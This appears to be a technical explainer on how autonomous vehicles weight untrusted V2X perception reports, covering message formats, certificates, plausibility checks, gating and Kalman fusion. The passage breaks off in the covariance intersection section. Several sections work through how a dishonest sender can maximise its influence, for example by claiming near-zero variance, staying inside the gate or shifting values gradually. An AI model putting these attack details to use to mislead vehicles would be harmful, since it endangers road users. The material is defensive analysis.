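# Weighting untrusted third-party observations in autonomous perception systems

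## What an outside observation is and how it can be wrong

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Many also receive observations from outside sources, such as a nearby car, an online service or a roadside unit (a fixed station with sensors and a radio). These sources report the position of something that the receiver's own sensors may have missed. Such a report can prevent a collision, but it can also be wrong, and the receiver usually cannot inspect the sensors or software that produced it. Weighting untrusted third-party observations means deciding how much each report should change the receiver's estimate of its surroundings, and what the receiver should then do.

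### Detections, tracks and blind spots

A perception system works in frames, each a set of sensor readings from nearly the same moment, such as a camera image or one sweep of the lidar. In each frame a detector, usually a trained neural network, draws a box, called a detection, around each object it finds. Detectors miss some real objects and report some that do not exist, so a second program, the tracker, links detections over successive frames into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and size. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), a study of shared perception in simulated city traffic, every vehicle and roadside unit has its own tracker, which filters out natural detection errors before the results are shared.

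An estimate is of little use without a measure of its likely error. The usual measure is variance, the expected squared error. A position estimate with a variance of 4 m² has a typical error of 2 m, the square root of the variance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true position is within about 3.9 m of the estimate (1.96 times the typical error) in 95% of cases. A track that estimates several quantities needs a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each quantity and shows how much each pair of errors varies together.

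A sensor's field of view is the space it can observe at a given moment, excluding anything hidden by other objects. It changes from frame to frame as traffic moves. Hallyburton and Pajic compute it by tracing rays from the lidar to the surfaces the laser hits and treating whatever lies behind them as out of view. Earlier work often assumed a fixed shape such as a circle. With a circle, a receiver would count it as an error when a source missed a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry.

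Autonomous vehicles use outside reports mainly because their own sensors have limited range and their views can be blocked. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications and found that sharing observations extends a vehicle's effective range and reduces the effect of occlusion, though most of the testing was done in simulation, on curated benchmarks or offline.

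A car approaches a crossroads where a building on the corner blocks most of its view of the side road. Through a gap, the car's sensors detect a vehicle about to cross and place it 50 m from the point where the two paths meet, with a variance of 4 m². A third vehicle, which the car has never dealt with, reports that the crossing vehicle was 46 m from that point at the same instant, and claims a variance of 1 m². If that variance is accurate, the third vehicle's measurement is more precise, but the variance, like the distance, is only that vehicle's claim.

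In a second version of the case, the car's own sensors detect nothing on the side road and only the stranger reports a vehicle there, so the car must decide whether that vehicle exists. Its own failure to detect anything is evidence against the report only to the extent that the reported spot is within its field of view. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) staged an attack at such a junction, in which the attacker reported a phantom car running a red light in a spot the victim could not see. A car that acts on a false report slows down or stops, which holds up traffic and risks a collision from behind. Ignoring a true report could put the car in the path of the crossing vehicle.

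### What arrives from outside

The stranger's report would most likely come as one entry in an object list. In Europe, vehicles and roadside units broadcast what their sensors have detected in Collective Perception Messages, a format that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) specifies in *Collective Perception Service* (2023). An older format, the Cooperative Awareness Message, carries only the sender's own position and motion. Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues point out in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) that this older format leaves out everything on the road that has no radio, such as pedestrians, animals and older cars. They name a standard from SAE, the American engineering society, as the North American counterpart to ETSI's work, and its format is the Sensor Data Sharing Message.

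Each object in ETSI's format must have a position and a time of measurement. Speed, acceleration, orientation, size and class are optional. The sender gives every position or motion value an estimated error margin, meant to cover the true value in 95% of cases. If the errors follow a bell curve, the variance is the square of the margin divided by 1.96, so the stranger's variance of 1 m² would be sent as a margin of about 1.96 m. The message can also describe the sender's sensors, their fields of view, and regions that the sender found empty. The object list may be incomplete. For example, ETSI's rules allow a message to omit a car that has hardly moved since the previous message, so a missing entry is much weaker evidence of empty road than an explicit report.

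The aircraft equivalent of the Cooperative Awareness Message is Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which an aircraft works out its own position, normally from satellite navigation, and broadcasts it by radio. A receiver that relies on these broadcasts inherits any error in the other aircraft's navigation and gets nothing from an aircraft without a transmitter. Maps and traffic services also supply outside observations, but they are updated less often. 5GAA's *Creating Trust in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a white paper from a car and telecommunications industry association, lists maps and positioning data among the external data that higher levels of automation depend on.

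### How much the receiver can inspect

A source can send less-processed data instead of a finished list. Engineers divide fusion, the merging of data from several sources, into three levels according to how much processing the sender does first.

In early fusion, the sender transmits raw sensor data, such as a lidar point cloud. The receiver aligns this data with its own and runs its own detector on the combined data. It can therefore check the evidence for an object, such as whether the laser points on a supposed car form a plausible surface, although a determined dishonest sender can fabricate points too. Sending raw data also takes a lot of radio bandwidth. Hu and colleagues add that even modest timing or calibration errors make the geometry of the merged scene inconsistent.

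Intermediate fusion uses feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from the sensor data before it produces a detection. The 2025 survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* describes this as the mainstream approach. Each vehicle encodes its own data, the vehicles exchange the features, and a decoder turns the merged features into detections. No number in the grid stands for "a car at 46 m", so a receiver that doubts the source has no separate claim to check until a network has decoded the features. According to *SimBEV2X* (2026), intermediate fusion also assumes that all participants use the same feature-extracting network, and accuracy falls sharply if they do not.

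In late fusion, senders share lists of detected objects. The receiver matches entries that seem to describe the same object and combines their positions, speeds and sizes. It can read each claim but not the evidence behind it. *SafeCoop* (2025) describes the format as compact and interpretable, but says that a sender's errors pass to others with little opportunity for correction. *PEARL* (2026) warns that carelessly merging false or misaligned detections can increase the number of detection errors. Late fusion also cannot recover an object that every sender's detector has missed.

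The sources disagree about which level performs best. *SimBEV2X* ranks intermediate fusion above early and late fusion, whereas Hu and colleagues treat early fusion as close to an upper bound on performance, provided that timing, calibration and bandwidth are all good. The ranking matters less for vehicles from different makers, which are unlikely to share a neural network. ETSI's message carries objects, so the junction example is a case of late fusion.

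### Five ways of being wrong

Suppose the crossing vehicle is really at 50 m and the stranger's report of 46 m is wrong. The right response depends on what caused the error.

Random noise is usually the least harmful kind of error because it scatters measurements around the true value, so the errors of independent measurements partly cancel when averaged. The average of four independent reports, each with a variance of 1 m², has a variance of 0.25 m². Detectors also randomly miss objects or report ones that aren't there, and tracking over several frames removes many of these errors. Noise does the most harm when the sender misjudges its variance, for example by reporting 1 m² when the true variance is 9 m².

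A constant bias shifts every measurement the same way, so averaging one source's reports does not remove it. A likely origin is the sender's error about its own position, because ETSI's format gives object positions relative to the sender. If a vehicle's navigation places it 2 m too far north, every object it reports will also appear 2 m too far north. A one-degree heading error displaces an object 50 m away by about 0.9 m. The sender's software does not detect the bias and so leaves it out of the claimed variance. If the claimed variance is 1 m² and the hidden bias is 2 m, the expected squared error is 1 + 2² = 5 m².

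A report can also be stale, meaning that it was correct when the sender made the measurement but no longer is. A vehicle at 10 m/s covers 4 m in 0.4 s, so two perfect measurements taken 0.4 s apart could differ by as much as the two figures at the junction. ETSI requires each object's measurement time to account for processing delays, so the receiver can predict where the object has moved since. The prediction fails if the sender's clock is wrong or the vehicle brakes in the meantime.

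Copying can cause errors even when every figure is accurate. Suppose a roadside unit receives the stranger's 46 m and passes it on as its own observation. The car now has two reports that agree. If it treats them as independent, it will compute a variance of 0.5 m² for their average, when the true figure is still 1 m², and any mistake by the stranger will seem to be confirmed by a second source. Hallyburton and Pajic use the term "rumors" for data that a network counts twice because nobody has modelled the connection between the copies. Some systems relay data by design. 5GAA, for example, describes a server at a junction that collects the messages of all the vehicles there and sends back a merged list. A sender can label relayed data. ETSI's vocabulary for vehicle data includes *s4auto:ItsAggregationSensor*, which covers systems that aggregate information from other received messages. The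 label marks data as second-hand but does not by itself identify who made the original measurement.

Deliberate falsehood is the hardest to handle, because a liar can imitate any of the other four. Hallyburton and Pajic consider attackers who add objects that do not exist (spoofing), leave out real ones (removal), or misstate the positions of real objects or of themselves. They also classify false objects by whether they stay in one place, wander at random, or follow a planned path that a real vehicle could drive. The last kind matters most, because ordinary tracking already discards objects that move impossibly.

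Ansari and colleagues reviewed an earlier ETSI report on the same message and identified 16 attacks, rating two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. In one, an attacker whose sensors reach 100 m claims a range of 200 m and reports an object at 190 m, which a single receiver cannot refute. In another, the attacker declares an area empty although an object stands in it, and the receiver can discover this only when it comes within sight of the area. An attacker can also copy real objects from other vehicles' messages and change only their locations, so that the fakes have realistic sizes and speeds.

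The sender's own quality figures offer little protection. ETSI's format has an optional score for how likely an object is to exist, which the sender computes from its detector's confidence, its record of successful detections and how long it has known about the object. The age component reaches its maximum after 1.5 seconds, so an attacker who keeps reporting a phantom object for that long can claim the full age score while still following the formula.

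### Signatures, insiders and the word "untrusted"

Cryptography deals with part of the problem. Under the European scheme, the sender signs each message with a private key, and a certificate shows which kinds of message the holder may send. A valid signature shows that a certificate holder sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show that there is a car at 46 m, because a sender can validly sign a false position. Ansari and colleagues call such data "authenticated-but-wrong". The receiver may also be unable to tell whether it has met the sending station before, because many vehicles change their identifiers to protect their occupants' privacy.

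An insider is a participant with valid credentials that sends false reports, whether through malice or fault. Hallyburton and Pajic use the word more narrowly, for an attacker who holds valid keys. The wider meaning is more useful to a receiver, which has only the report and must handle errors from a miscalibrated lidar as well as deliberate falsehoods. 5GAA notes that cryptography alone cannot stop insiders, and lists mechanical defects, failed control units and declining sensor accuracy as non-malicious causes of bad data. Malice and fault can also overlap. In one attack that Ansari and colleagues describe, someone blinds an honest vehicle's sensors from a distance. The vehicle then fails to report objects it should have detected, and a misbehaviour detection system may well classify it as the attacker.

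Hallyburton and Pajic call a source "untrusted" when the receiver has not yet learned enough to trust or distrust it. On their scale, it falls between distrusted sources, which the receiver has reason to think unreliable, and trusted ones. They treat trust as a mixture of competence and integrity, which a system can estimate as a number between 0 and 1. Asavisanu and colleagues instead use "untrusted" for vehicles on probation, whose reports other vehicles check but do not use for driving. The stranger at the junction is untrusted in Hallyburton and Pajic's sense, because it has valid credentials but no history with the car, and nothing is known against it.

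## Checking a report before using it

The car tests the stranger's message about the crossing vehicle before using the 46 m figure to update its own estimate. It first checks the message's signature and age. It then converts the position into its own coordinates and clock, checks that the values are physically possible, and compares them with what its own sensors detect. The last test, the gate, checks whether the remaining difference is larger than the two variances can explain.

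### Certificates and signatures

In the EU's connected-vehicle services, called cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS), vehicles and roadside units rely on a public key infrastructure, a hierarchy of organisations that vouch for each other's cryptographic keys. A Policy Authority decides which root certificate authorities to accept, and a Trust List Manager signs the list of them, according to the *C-ITS ECA Overview* from the certificate software vendor Keyfactor. The European Commission's *C-ITS Point of Contact (CPOC) Protocol* (2019) sets out how a contact point collects the root certificates for this list, the European Certificate Trust List.

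Below the roots, an enrolment authority gives each vehicle or roadside unit a long-term credential. The vehicle uses this credential to get authorisation tickets, which ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for transport systems, describes as short-lived pseudonym certificates. The vehicle signs its messages with these tickets, so other road users never see the long-term credential.

The car checks the stranger's message by verifying its signature with the key in the ticket, then the issuing authority's signature on the ticket, and so on up to a root on the trust list. ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehaviour Detection* (TR 103 460, 2020) also lists tests of the time stamp, the certificate's region and validity period, the structure of the signature and the presence of a payload. Comparing the sender's permissions with the message's content is optional, and ETSI warns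 that some non-genuine messages may pass as a result.

These tests stop outsiders who have no valid key, but they don't stop false reports signed with a valid one. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) describes three ways this can happen: a thief uses stolen keys, an attacker alters the data inside a legitimate device before the device signs it, or a faulty sensor supplies bad values.

Removing a known insider can also take months. In active revocation, the authorities send every vehicle a list of certificates to reject. In passive revocation, they only refuse to issue new certificates and wait for the old ones to expire. ETSI reports that the first release of the EU's certificate policy required only passive revocation and allowed a vehicle to store certificates for up to three months ahead. Under those rules, an insider could keep sending validly signed messages for up to three months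 after the authorities decided to exclude it.

### Who gets onto the trust list

A signature is only as trustworthy as the organisation at the top of its certificate chain. In *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, a talk published by the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, Misell (2026) points out that anyone with a cheap ESP32 microcontroller can send and receive these messages, because they travel as simple Wi-Fi packets. Certificates are therefore the main barrier to false messages. According to its summary, the talk is meant to show members of the public how to get their own root authority onto the EU's trust list.

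*Comparison of Credential Management Systems Based on the Standards of IEEE, ETSI* (2026) reports in its acknowledgements that the European list now includes the root certificate its authors developed for the study. This makes Misell's claim credible, but the claim's importance depends on which edition of the list includes the certificate, and the acknowledgements do not name it. The "L0" edition is mainly for test and pilot deployments, according to TeskaLabs' *C-ITS*, a 2021 supplier's notice. A root on a test list should have no effect on a production car that accepts only a stricter list.

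Auditors also certify issuers against the EU's certificate policy. TÜV NORD's *Customer list Trust Service Provider according to C-ITS Certificate Policy* shows one American issuer, INTEGRITY Security Services, with a certificate valid until August 2028, and two Volkswagen entries that expired in February 2026. Customers choose whether to appear on the list, so Volkswagen may have renewed elsewhere or not published a renewal. The standards also have weaknesses. Taherkordi, Hughes and Preneel surveyed standards, research and EU pilot projects for vehicle communication and found multiple security and privacy shortcomings, as well as inconsistencies between standards.

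### Age, clock and coordinates

A recorded message keeps its valid signature when replayed, so the car compares the time stamp with its own clock and rejects anything too old. 5GAA considers an unmodified replay easy to catch this way. But an insider can put a new time stamp on old data and sign it again, and the message will then pass the age check. The time stamp also shows only when the sender produced the message, not when it measured each object, so the car must use each object's separate measurement time.

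The car then converts the position by rotating the object's offset from the sender according to the sender's heading, adding the sender's position, and expressing the result relative to itself. It also accounts for the object's motion by adding speed × elapsed time to the object's position.

A delay in a report causes little position error if the receiving car knows how long the delay is and corrects for it. Suppose the sender measured a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, and the measurement is 100 ms old. If the receiving car ignores the delay, its estimate of the vehicle's position is 2 m out. If it corrects for the delay, a mistake of 1 m/s in the speed leaves an error of 0.1 m, and hard braking at 8 m/s² during those 100 ms adds 0.04 m. But if the sender's clock is 100 ms wrong, the car corrects for the wrong interval and the error is 2 m again.

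Errors in the sender's pose (its position and heading) add to this. If the sender's position is off by 1 m and its heading by one degree, the heading error adds another 0.9 m at a distance of 50 m. Together with the clock error, these could displace the reported vehicle by 3.9 m if all three pointed the same way. An honest sender could therefore produce almost the entire 4 m difference at the junction.

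If the receiver knows how large such errors typically are, it can include them in the variance. For independent errors, the total is

claimed variance + position variance + (distance × heading error)² + (speed × clock error)²

with the heading error in radians. Taking the figures above as typical errors gives 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 4 = 6.8 m², nearly seven times what the sender claimed. The conversion itself rejects nothing, but if the receiver leaves these terms out, the later tests will treat ordinary misalignment as a contradiction. In the junction example, 46 m and 1 m² are the figures after conversion.

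### Values that cannot be true

A plausibility check looks for values that could not describe real traffic. ETSI's 2020 study sorts these checks into four levels by what the receiver compares the message with. The last column of the table follows from the definitions.

| Level | Compared with | Example of a failure | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical limits | A passenger car faster than 70 m/s | A false position with ordinary values |
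| 2 | The same sender's earlier messages | A change of position that disagrees with the speed | A constant offset or a smooth invented path |
| 3 | Maps and nearby traffic | A car off the road or overlapping another car | An invented car in an empty lane |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors and radio measurements | A position that disagrees with the lidar | Objects beyond the reach of those measurements |

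For passenger cars, ETSI also treats acceleration or braking above 12 m/s², a turning radius below 3.9 m and a yaw rate (speed of rotation) above 1.5 radians per second as implausible. Motorcycles, buses and lorries need other values. The limits are loose enough that a working car should rarely break them, but many false reports also stay within them, such as one describing a phantom car that drives down the side road at 15 m/s and brakes gently.

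ETSI designed these checks for Cooperative Awareness Messages. A receiver can apply many of them to each entry in an object list, and it can also check that the object was within the sender's sensor range. But the sender supplies both the object and the range, so it can exaggerate the range to include the object, as in the attack that Ansari and colleagues describe. Overlapping objects are better evidence of an error, although two honest reports of neighbouring cars can overlap if each position is off by a metre. ETSI notes that a check can account for the stated error margins.

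Another check flags a vehicle as suspicious if it suddenly appears close by, because a real car on an open road should first come into range at a distance. At the junction, however, the building hides vehicles until they are near, so this check would flag many whose reports are true.

Radio measurements give the receiver some evidence that doesn't come from the contents of the report. Signal strength gives a rough distance to the transmitter, the angle of arrival gives its direction, and the Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion) gives its relative speed. These measurements can expose a roadside transmitter that claims to be a moving car. They test only the sender's position, though, so a sender that reports its own position truthfully can still lie about the crossing vehicle. ETSI adds that the accuracy of these methods is open to dispute because of how radio waves propagate.

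In 2018, So, Sharma and Petit combined several plausibility checks with machine learning by using the results as inputs to two standard classifiers, k-nearest neighbours and a support vector machine. They trained and tested these on VeReMi, a simulated dataset with five kinds of misbehaviour: a fixed position, a constant offset from the true position, a random position, a random offset, and a vehicle that eventually appears to stop. According to ETSI, the support vector machine performed slightly better. ETSI's summary includes neither detection rates nor false-positive rates, so a carmaker cannot use it to estimate how many honest vehicles either classifier would flag.

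Some of the five kinds are easier to detect than others. A car that reports 15 m/s should move 1.5 m between messages sent 100 ms apart, so a fixed position soon contradicts the reported speed, and a random position contradicts it almost at once. A constant offset is much harder to detect. If the attacker adds 100 m to every position, the differences between successive positions remain correct, and the reports pass every level 2 check. The receiver needs a map, a radio measurement or its own sensors to detect the offset.

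Evidence for such detectors is still limited. In 2022, 5GAA counted only 20 attack types that researchers had tested, all on messages vehicles send about themselves. ETSI describes the methods it reviewed as scientific investigations rather than the results of practical implementations and field trials.

### Reporting a failed check, and what the standards leave open

A car that finds a suspicious message can reject it and report the sender to a Misbehaviour Authority, a central body that collects reports and can have certificates revoked. 5GAA calls the car's part local detection and the authority's part global detection. It defines misbehaviour as any transmission of incorrect data, whether deliberate or accidental.

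The authority cannot assume that the reporter is honest. ETSI rates evidence from levels 1 and 2 as fully reliable because it consists of the suspect's own signed messages. Level 3 evidence is partly reliable, since maps can be wrong and an attacker can forge the surrounding traffic. Level 4 evidence ranks lowest because the reporter can invent its own sensor readings, so the level 4 comparison is the hardest to prove to anyone else, even though it is the best at exposing a consistent lie.

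5GAA warns that attackers can exploit this system too. They can falsely accuse an honest vehicle and make the accusation more convincing with a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles. They can also learn a detector's threshold and stay just below it. Detectors can also flag an honest vehicle by mistake, and its messages may then be ignored or its certificates revoked.

An annex to ETSI's 2020 study discusses Collective Perception Messages, the type the stranger sends. An attacker using awareness messages needs a separate certificate for each phantom car, but needs only one to put a whole fleet in a Collective Perception Message's object list. But object lists also give a receiver several descriptions of the same road, and detecting misbehaviour depends on this redundancy. According to the annex, the existing checks should work for the fields that both formats share, and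 the remaining fields need new checks.

It leaves six matters open:

- which kinds of misbehaviour are possible in these messages;
- how their contents could improve checks on awareness messages;
- which techniques could detect false object lists;
- how to make the format harder to manipulate;
- how to give the authority evidence;
- whether the links between components inside a vehicle or roadside unit need a standard.

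ETSI does not appear to have replaced its 2020 study. The GlobalSpec standards catalogue lists the 2020 edition as current, although a catalogue can lag behind. ETSI has since written a separate standard for the reports that vehicles send to the authority. It published the first edition in January 2023 and the second, *Misbehaviour Reporting service*, in January 2026. The second edition still cites the 2020 study for the analysis of detection, and adds a fifth class of check, which compares a message with messages of other types or from other senders.

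The 2026 standard has dedicated report formats for awareness messages, hazard warnings and the American Basic Safety Message, but none for collective perception. It also does not cover how the receiving vehicle itself responds. In 2022, 5GAA listed no earlier work on that response and left open whether a vehicle should discard all later messages from an attacker.

### Comparing the report with the car's own estimate

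The car's own sensors can test a report only within their field of view. If they detect nothing at the reported position, the car needs a different calculation to judge whether the object exists. In the first version of the junction example, the car detects a vehicle at 50 m (variance 4 m²) and the stranger detects one at 46 m (variance 1 m²). The gate tests whether both measurements could be of the same vehicle.

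Each figure is the true distance plus an error. Subtracting one from the other removes the true distance and leaves only the difference between the errors. If the errors are independent and have an average of zero, the variance of that difference is the sum of the two variances:

4 + 1 = 5 m²

The difference itself is 4 m. Squaring it and dividing by its variance gives

d² = (50 − 46)² / (4 + 1) = 16/5 = 3.2

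If both errors follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and falls below 6.63 in 99% of cases. Here d² is 3.2, so the report passes. Two sound measurements with these variances would differ by 4 m or more about 7% of the time, so the disagreement is unusual but not strong evidence of a fault.

For a position in two dimensions, the car divides by the sum of the covariance matrices instead: d² = **e**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**e**, where **e** is the vector of differences and **S** is the summed matrix. The 99% limit is then 9.21.

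A false report can pass the gate. With these variances, the 99% gate accepts any distance from 44.2 to 55.8 m. Suppose the crossing vehicle is at 50 m and a dishonest sender reports 55 m. The result is 25/5 = 5, so the report passes despite its 5 m error. An attacker who can see the real vehicle can easily choose such a value, and can repeat small shifts over many frames.

The sender can also widen the gate by claiming a larger variance. If it claims 9 m² instead of 1 m², the sum becomes 13 m² and the car accepts values between 40.7 and 59.3 m. But the larger variance also reduces the report's weight when the car combines the two estimates, which limits how far the report can move the result.

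Unintentional faults often pass as well. A 100 ms clock error on a vehicle moving at 20 m/s shifts every reported position by 2 m. With the junction's variances, the 99% gate would still accept about 95% of those reports, compared with 99% from a source without the fault.

A tighter gate catches more false reports but relies more on the car's own estimate. Suppose the stranger is right and the vehicle is at 46 m, so the car's estimate of 50 m is 4 m too long. An error this large is twice the car's typical error of 2 m and happens about one time in twenty, even with well-calibrated sensors. The last column of the table shows how many reports the car would then reject from an honest source whose reports are scattered around 46 m with a variance of 1 m².

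| Gate | Accepted distances | The report of 46 m | Honest reports rejected on average | Rejected when the car is 4 m out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (limit 6.63) | 44.2–55.8 m | Passes | 1% | 4% |
| 95% (limit 3.84) | 45.6–54.4 m | Passes | 5% | 35% |
| 90% (limit 2.71) | 46.3–53.7 m | Fails | 10% | 63% |

With the 90% gate, the car would discard most of the reports that could correct its mistake. If the cause is a lasting fault, such as a badly calibrated lidar, this will continue in later frames, and the car may wrongly rate the stranger as unreliable.

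## Combining an outside position estimate with one's own

The stranger's report passed the 99% gate, so the car has two estimates of the crossing vehicle's distance. Its own is 50 m, with a variance of 4 m², and the stranger's is 46 m, with a claimed variance of 1 m². The car needs a single distance to plan with, and its variance.

### Weighting by inverse variance

A weighted average is the simplest way to merge the two. Let P be the variance of the car's own estimate, R the variance the stranger claims, and k the weight on the stranger's report. The car's own estimate gets the remaining weight, 1 − k. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the average is

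V = (1 − k)²P + k²R

To find the weight that makes V smallest, set its derivative with respect to k to zero: −2(1 − k)P + 2kR = 0. This gives

k = P / (P + R)

and, after substitution, 1/V = 1/P + 1/R. Each input's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance, hence the name inverse-variance weighting.

At the junction k is 4/5, so the combined distance is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 46 = 46.8 m. Since 1/V = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, the combined variance V is 0.8 m², lower than either input's. An equal-weight average would give 48 m with a variance of 1.25 m², which is worse than using the stranger's report alone. In *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, Graf (2026) works through the same variances for a satellite fix that refines an earlier position estimate, and notes that the inverse variances add but the typical errors don't, so errors of 2 m and 1 m combine to 0.89 m.

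Many trackers do this calculation inside a Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. The filter first predicts where the object has moved and increases the variance to allow for unpredictable motion. It then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. When the measurement is of the distance itself, the correction at the junction goes as follows:

- difference between report and prediction: 46 − 50 = −4 m
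- expected variance of that difference: S = P + R = 5 m², the same sum as in the gate
- gain: K = P/S = 0.8
- corrected distance: 50 + 0.8 × (−4) = 46.8 m
- corrected variance: (1 − K)P = 0.8 m²

The gain K is the same as the weight k. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) reaches the same result by multiplying two bell curves, which gives a narrower bell curve. For several quantities, covariance matrices replace the variances: **Σ** = (**Σ**₁⁻¹ + **Σ**₂⁻¹)⁻¹ and **μ** = **Σ**(**Σ**₁⁻¹**μ**₁ + **Σ**₂⁻¹**μ**₂), where **μ** is the combined estimate. A report can then change the estimate a lot along the road and only a little across it.

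The formula for k does not include the two distances. The stranger's report gets 80% of the weight because of its claimed accuracy, which the filter does not check. If the report's true variance is 9 m², the car still uses k = 0.8, and the expected squared error is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 9 = 5.9 m², compared with the 0.8 m² the filter calculates. Ignoring the report would have kept the expected squared error at 4 m².

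Setting the combined estimate's real error equal to P shows that the report does harm when the source's true expected squared error exceeds P + 2R, which is 6 m² here. An honest sender could exceed this limit, since the position, heading and clock errors calculated for the conversion brought the total to 6.8 m².

### How a low claimed variance buys influence

A dishonest sender chooses both the distance it reports and the variance it claims. The gate restricts the distance, because the report passes only if it differs from the car's estimate by at most √(6.63(P + R)). The update then moves the estimate by K times that difference. Multiplying the two gives the largest shift that one accepted report can cause:

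largest shift = P/(P + R) × √(6.63(P + R)) = P·√(6.63/(P + R))

| Claimed variance R | Weight on the report | Largest accepted difference | Largest shift | Variance after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 100% | 5.15 m | 5.15 m | near 0 |
| 1 m² | 80% | 5.8 m | 4.6 m | 0.8 m² |
| 4 m² | 50% | 7.3 m | 3.6 m | 2.0 m² |
| 9 m² | 31% | 9.3 m | 2.9 m | 2.8 m² |

Claiming a larger variance widens the gate, but the report's weight falls faster than the gate grows, so the sender does best to claim near-perfect accuracy. This claim also lowers the variance of the car's combined estimate, so the car's later measurements barely correct the error. If the car accepts a report with a claimed variance of 0.01 m², its own next measurement, with a variance of 4 m², gets a weight of about 0.25%, before the filter adds any uncertainty for motion.

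The bound also grows with the car's own uncertainty. If a poor view left the car with a variance of 16 m², a report with a stated variance of 1 m² could move its estimate by 10 m. Outside reports are most useful when the car's own view is poor, but using them only then would not avoid the problem.

Without a gate, the standard update puts no limit on how far one false measurement can move the estimate. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) proves this by replacing one measurement with an arbitrary value and measuring how far the resulting estimate, including its uncertainty, departs from the original. That work and *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) both show that the effect is bounded if the filter gives a measurement less weight the further it lies from the prediction, provided the weight falls fast enough.

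Such a rule works like a gate with a gradual cutoff. For example, the car could multiply the claimed variance by 1 + (difference / 5 m)². The stranger's variance would rise from 1 m² to 1.64 m², its weight would fall from 80% to 71%, and no report claiming 1 m² could shift the estimate by more than 4.5 m. But the proofs assume a given measurement variance, and here the sender supplies it. A sender that claims 0.01 m² could still shift the estimate by up to 50 m, so the gradual rule needs a lower limit on R even more than the gate does.

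These limits apply to a single report. A sender that repeats a false distance in every frame can pull the track towards it, and as the track moves, the next false report differs less from it. The car can prevent this by keeping a separate estimate from its own sensors and testing every report against that estimate.

### Floors, inflation and measured errors

A variance floor is the smallest variance the receiver will use for an outside report. With a floor of 4 m², the car treats any lower claimed variance as 4 m², so one accepted report can shift the estimate by at most 3.6 m instead of 5.15 m. At the junction, the combined estimate becomes 48 m, with a calculated variance of 2 m².

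The floor reduces accuracy somewhat when the source is as good as it claims. The table gives the real expected squared error of the combined estimate, assuming the car's own variance of 4 m² is right.

| Source's true expected squared error | Car accepts the claim of 1 m² | Car applies a floor of 4 m² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m² (claim correct) | 0.8 m² | 1.25 m² |
| 5 m² (hidden bias of 2 m) | 3.4 m² | 2.25 m² |
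| 6.8 m² (misalignment) | 4.5 m² | 2.7 m² |
| 9 m² (claim far too low) | 5.9 m² | 3.25 m² |

The floor adds 0.45 m² of squared error if the stranger is accurate and removes 2.7 m² if the stranger's true variance is 9 m². With the floor, the report makes the car's estimate worse only when the report's true squared error exceeds 12 m². The car can still underestimate its error, as in the last three rows, which all exceed the 2 m² variance it would calculate.

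A receiver can also inflate the claimed variance instead of setting a minimum. Multiplying every claimed variance by four turns 1 m² into 4 m² but 0.01 m² into only 0.04 m², so it does little to limit a sender that greatly exaggerates its accuracy. Adding a fixed amount works better. The position, heading and clock terms from the coordinate conversion add 5.8 m² with the figures used there, even if the sender claims a variance of zero. The receiver can also scale the update by a trust score for the source.

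The best estimate of R would come from the source's past measurements. When the car and the source both see the same object, the average squared difference between their measurements should be P plus the source's true expected squared error, if their errors are independent. If that average is 13 m² and P is 4 m², the source's expected squared error is about 9 m², regardless of the figure it reports. An average signed difference that remains nonzero over many measurements suggests a constant bias in either the car or the source.

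This takes many comparisons. For normally distributed errors, the relative uncertainty of the average squared difference is about √(2/n) after n independent comparisons. With 50, the 13 m² is uncertain by 2.6 m², and with 10 by almost 6 m². Successive frames of one object add much less information than separate encounters, because an error in the sender's position can persist from frame to frame. The method also blames the source for the car's own errors. If the car's true variance is 6 m² rather than the assumed 4 m², the method overestimates the source's variance by 2 m². It also cannot assess a vehicle the car has never met, or one that has changed its identifier, so the car still needs a floor for the stranger at the junction.

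### One observation counted twice

Inverse-variance weighting assumes that errors are independent and that the reported variances are accurate. If a roadside unit passes on the stranger's 46 m estimate as its own observation, the errors are not independent, and the two copies together appear to have a variance of 0.5 m² instead of 1 m².

If the car combines both copies with its own estimate, it gets 46.4 m and calculates a variance of 0.44 m². The real expected squared error is 0.84 m², slightly worse than the 0.8 m² with one copy. With ten copies, the calculated variance falls to 0.1 m² while the real expected squared error rises to 0.95 m². The distance estimate becomes only slightly less accurate, but the car greatly overestimates its accuracy. This narrows the car's gate, so it may reject correct reports from other sources.

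The copied data can also be the car's own. If the car broadcasts its estimate and another vehicle merges it into a track and sends the track back, the car receives its own error as apparent confirmation. Leonardos and Daniilidis (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations*, compare this to the spread of rumours in social networks. They warn that ignoring such links makes estimates overconfident and can cause a filter to diverge, meaning its estimate drifts away from the truth.

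The car could correct the weights if it knew how strongly the errors were correlated, but it would need the history of every exchange in the network, which vehicles don't have the time or bandwidth to share. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* that assuming any particular correlation, including zero, can understate the error. A safe method therefore has to allow for every possible correlation.

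### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann devised covariance intersection for this purpose. It resembles inverse-variance weighting, but the two inputs share one unit of weight instead of counting in full:

1/V = ω/P + (1 − ω)/R

combined estimate = V × (ω × own estimate/P + (1 − ω) × report/R)

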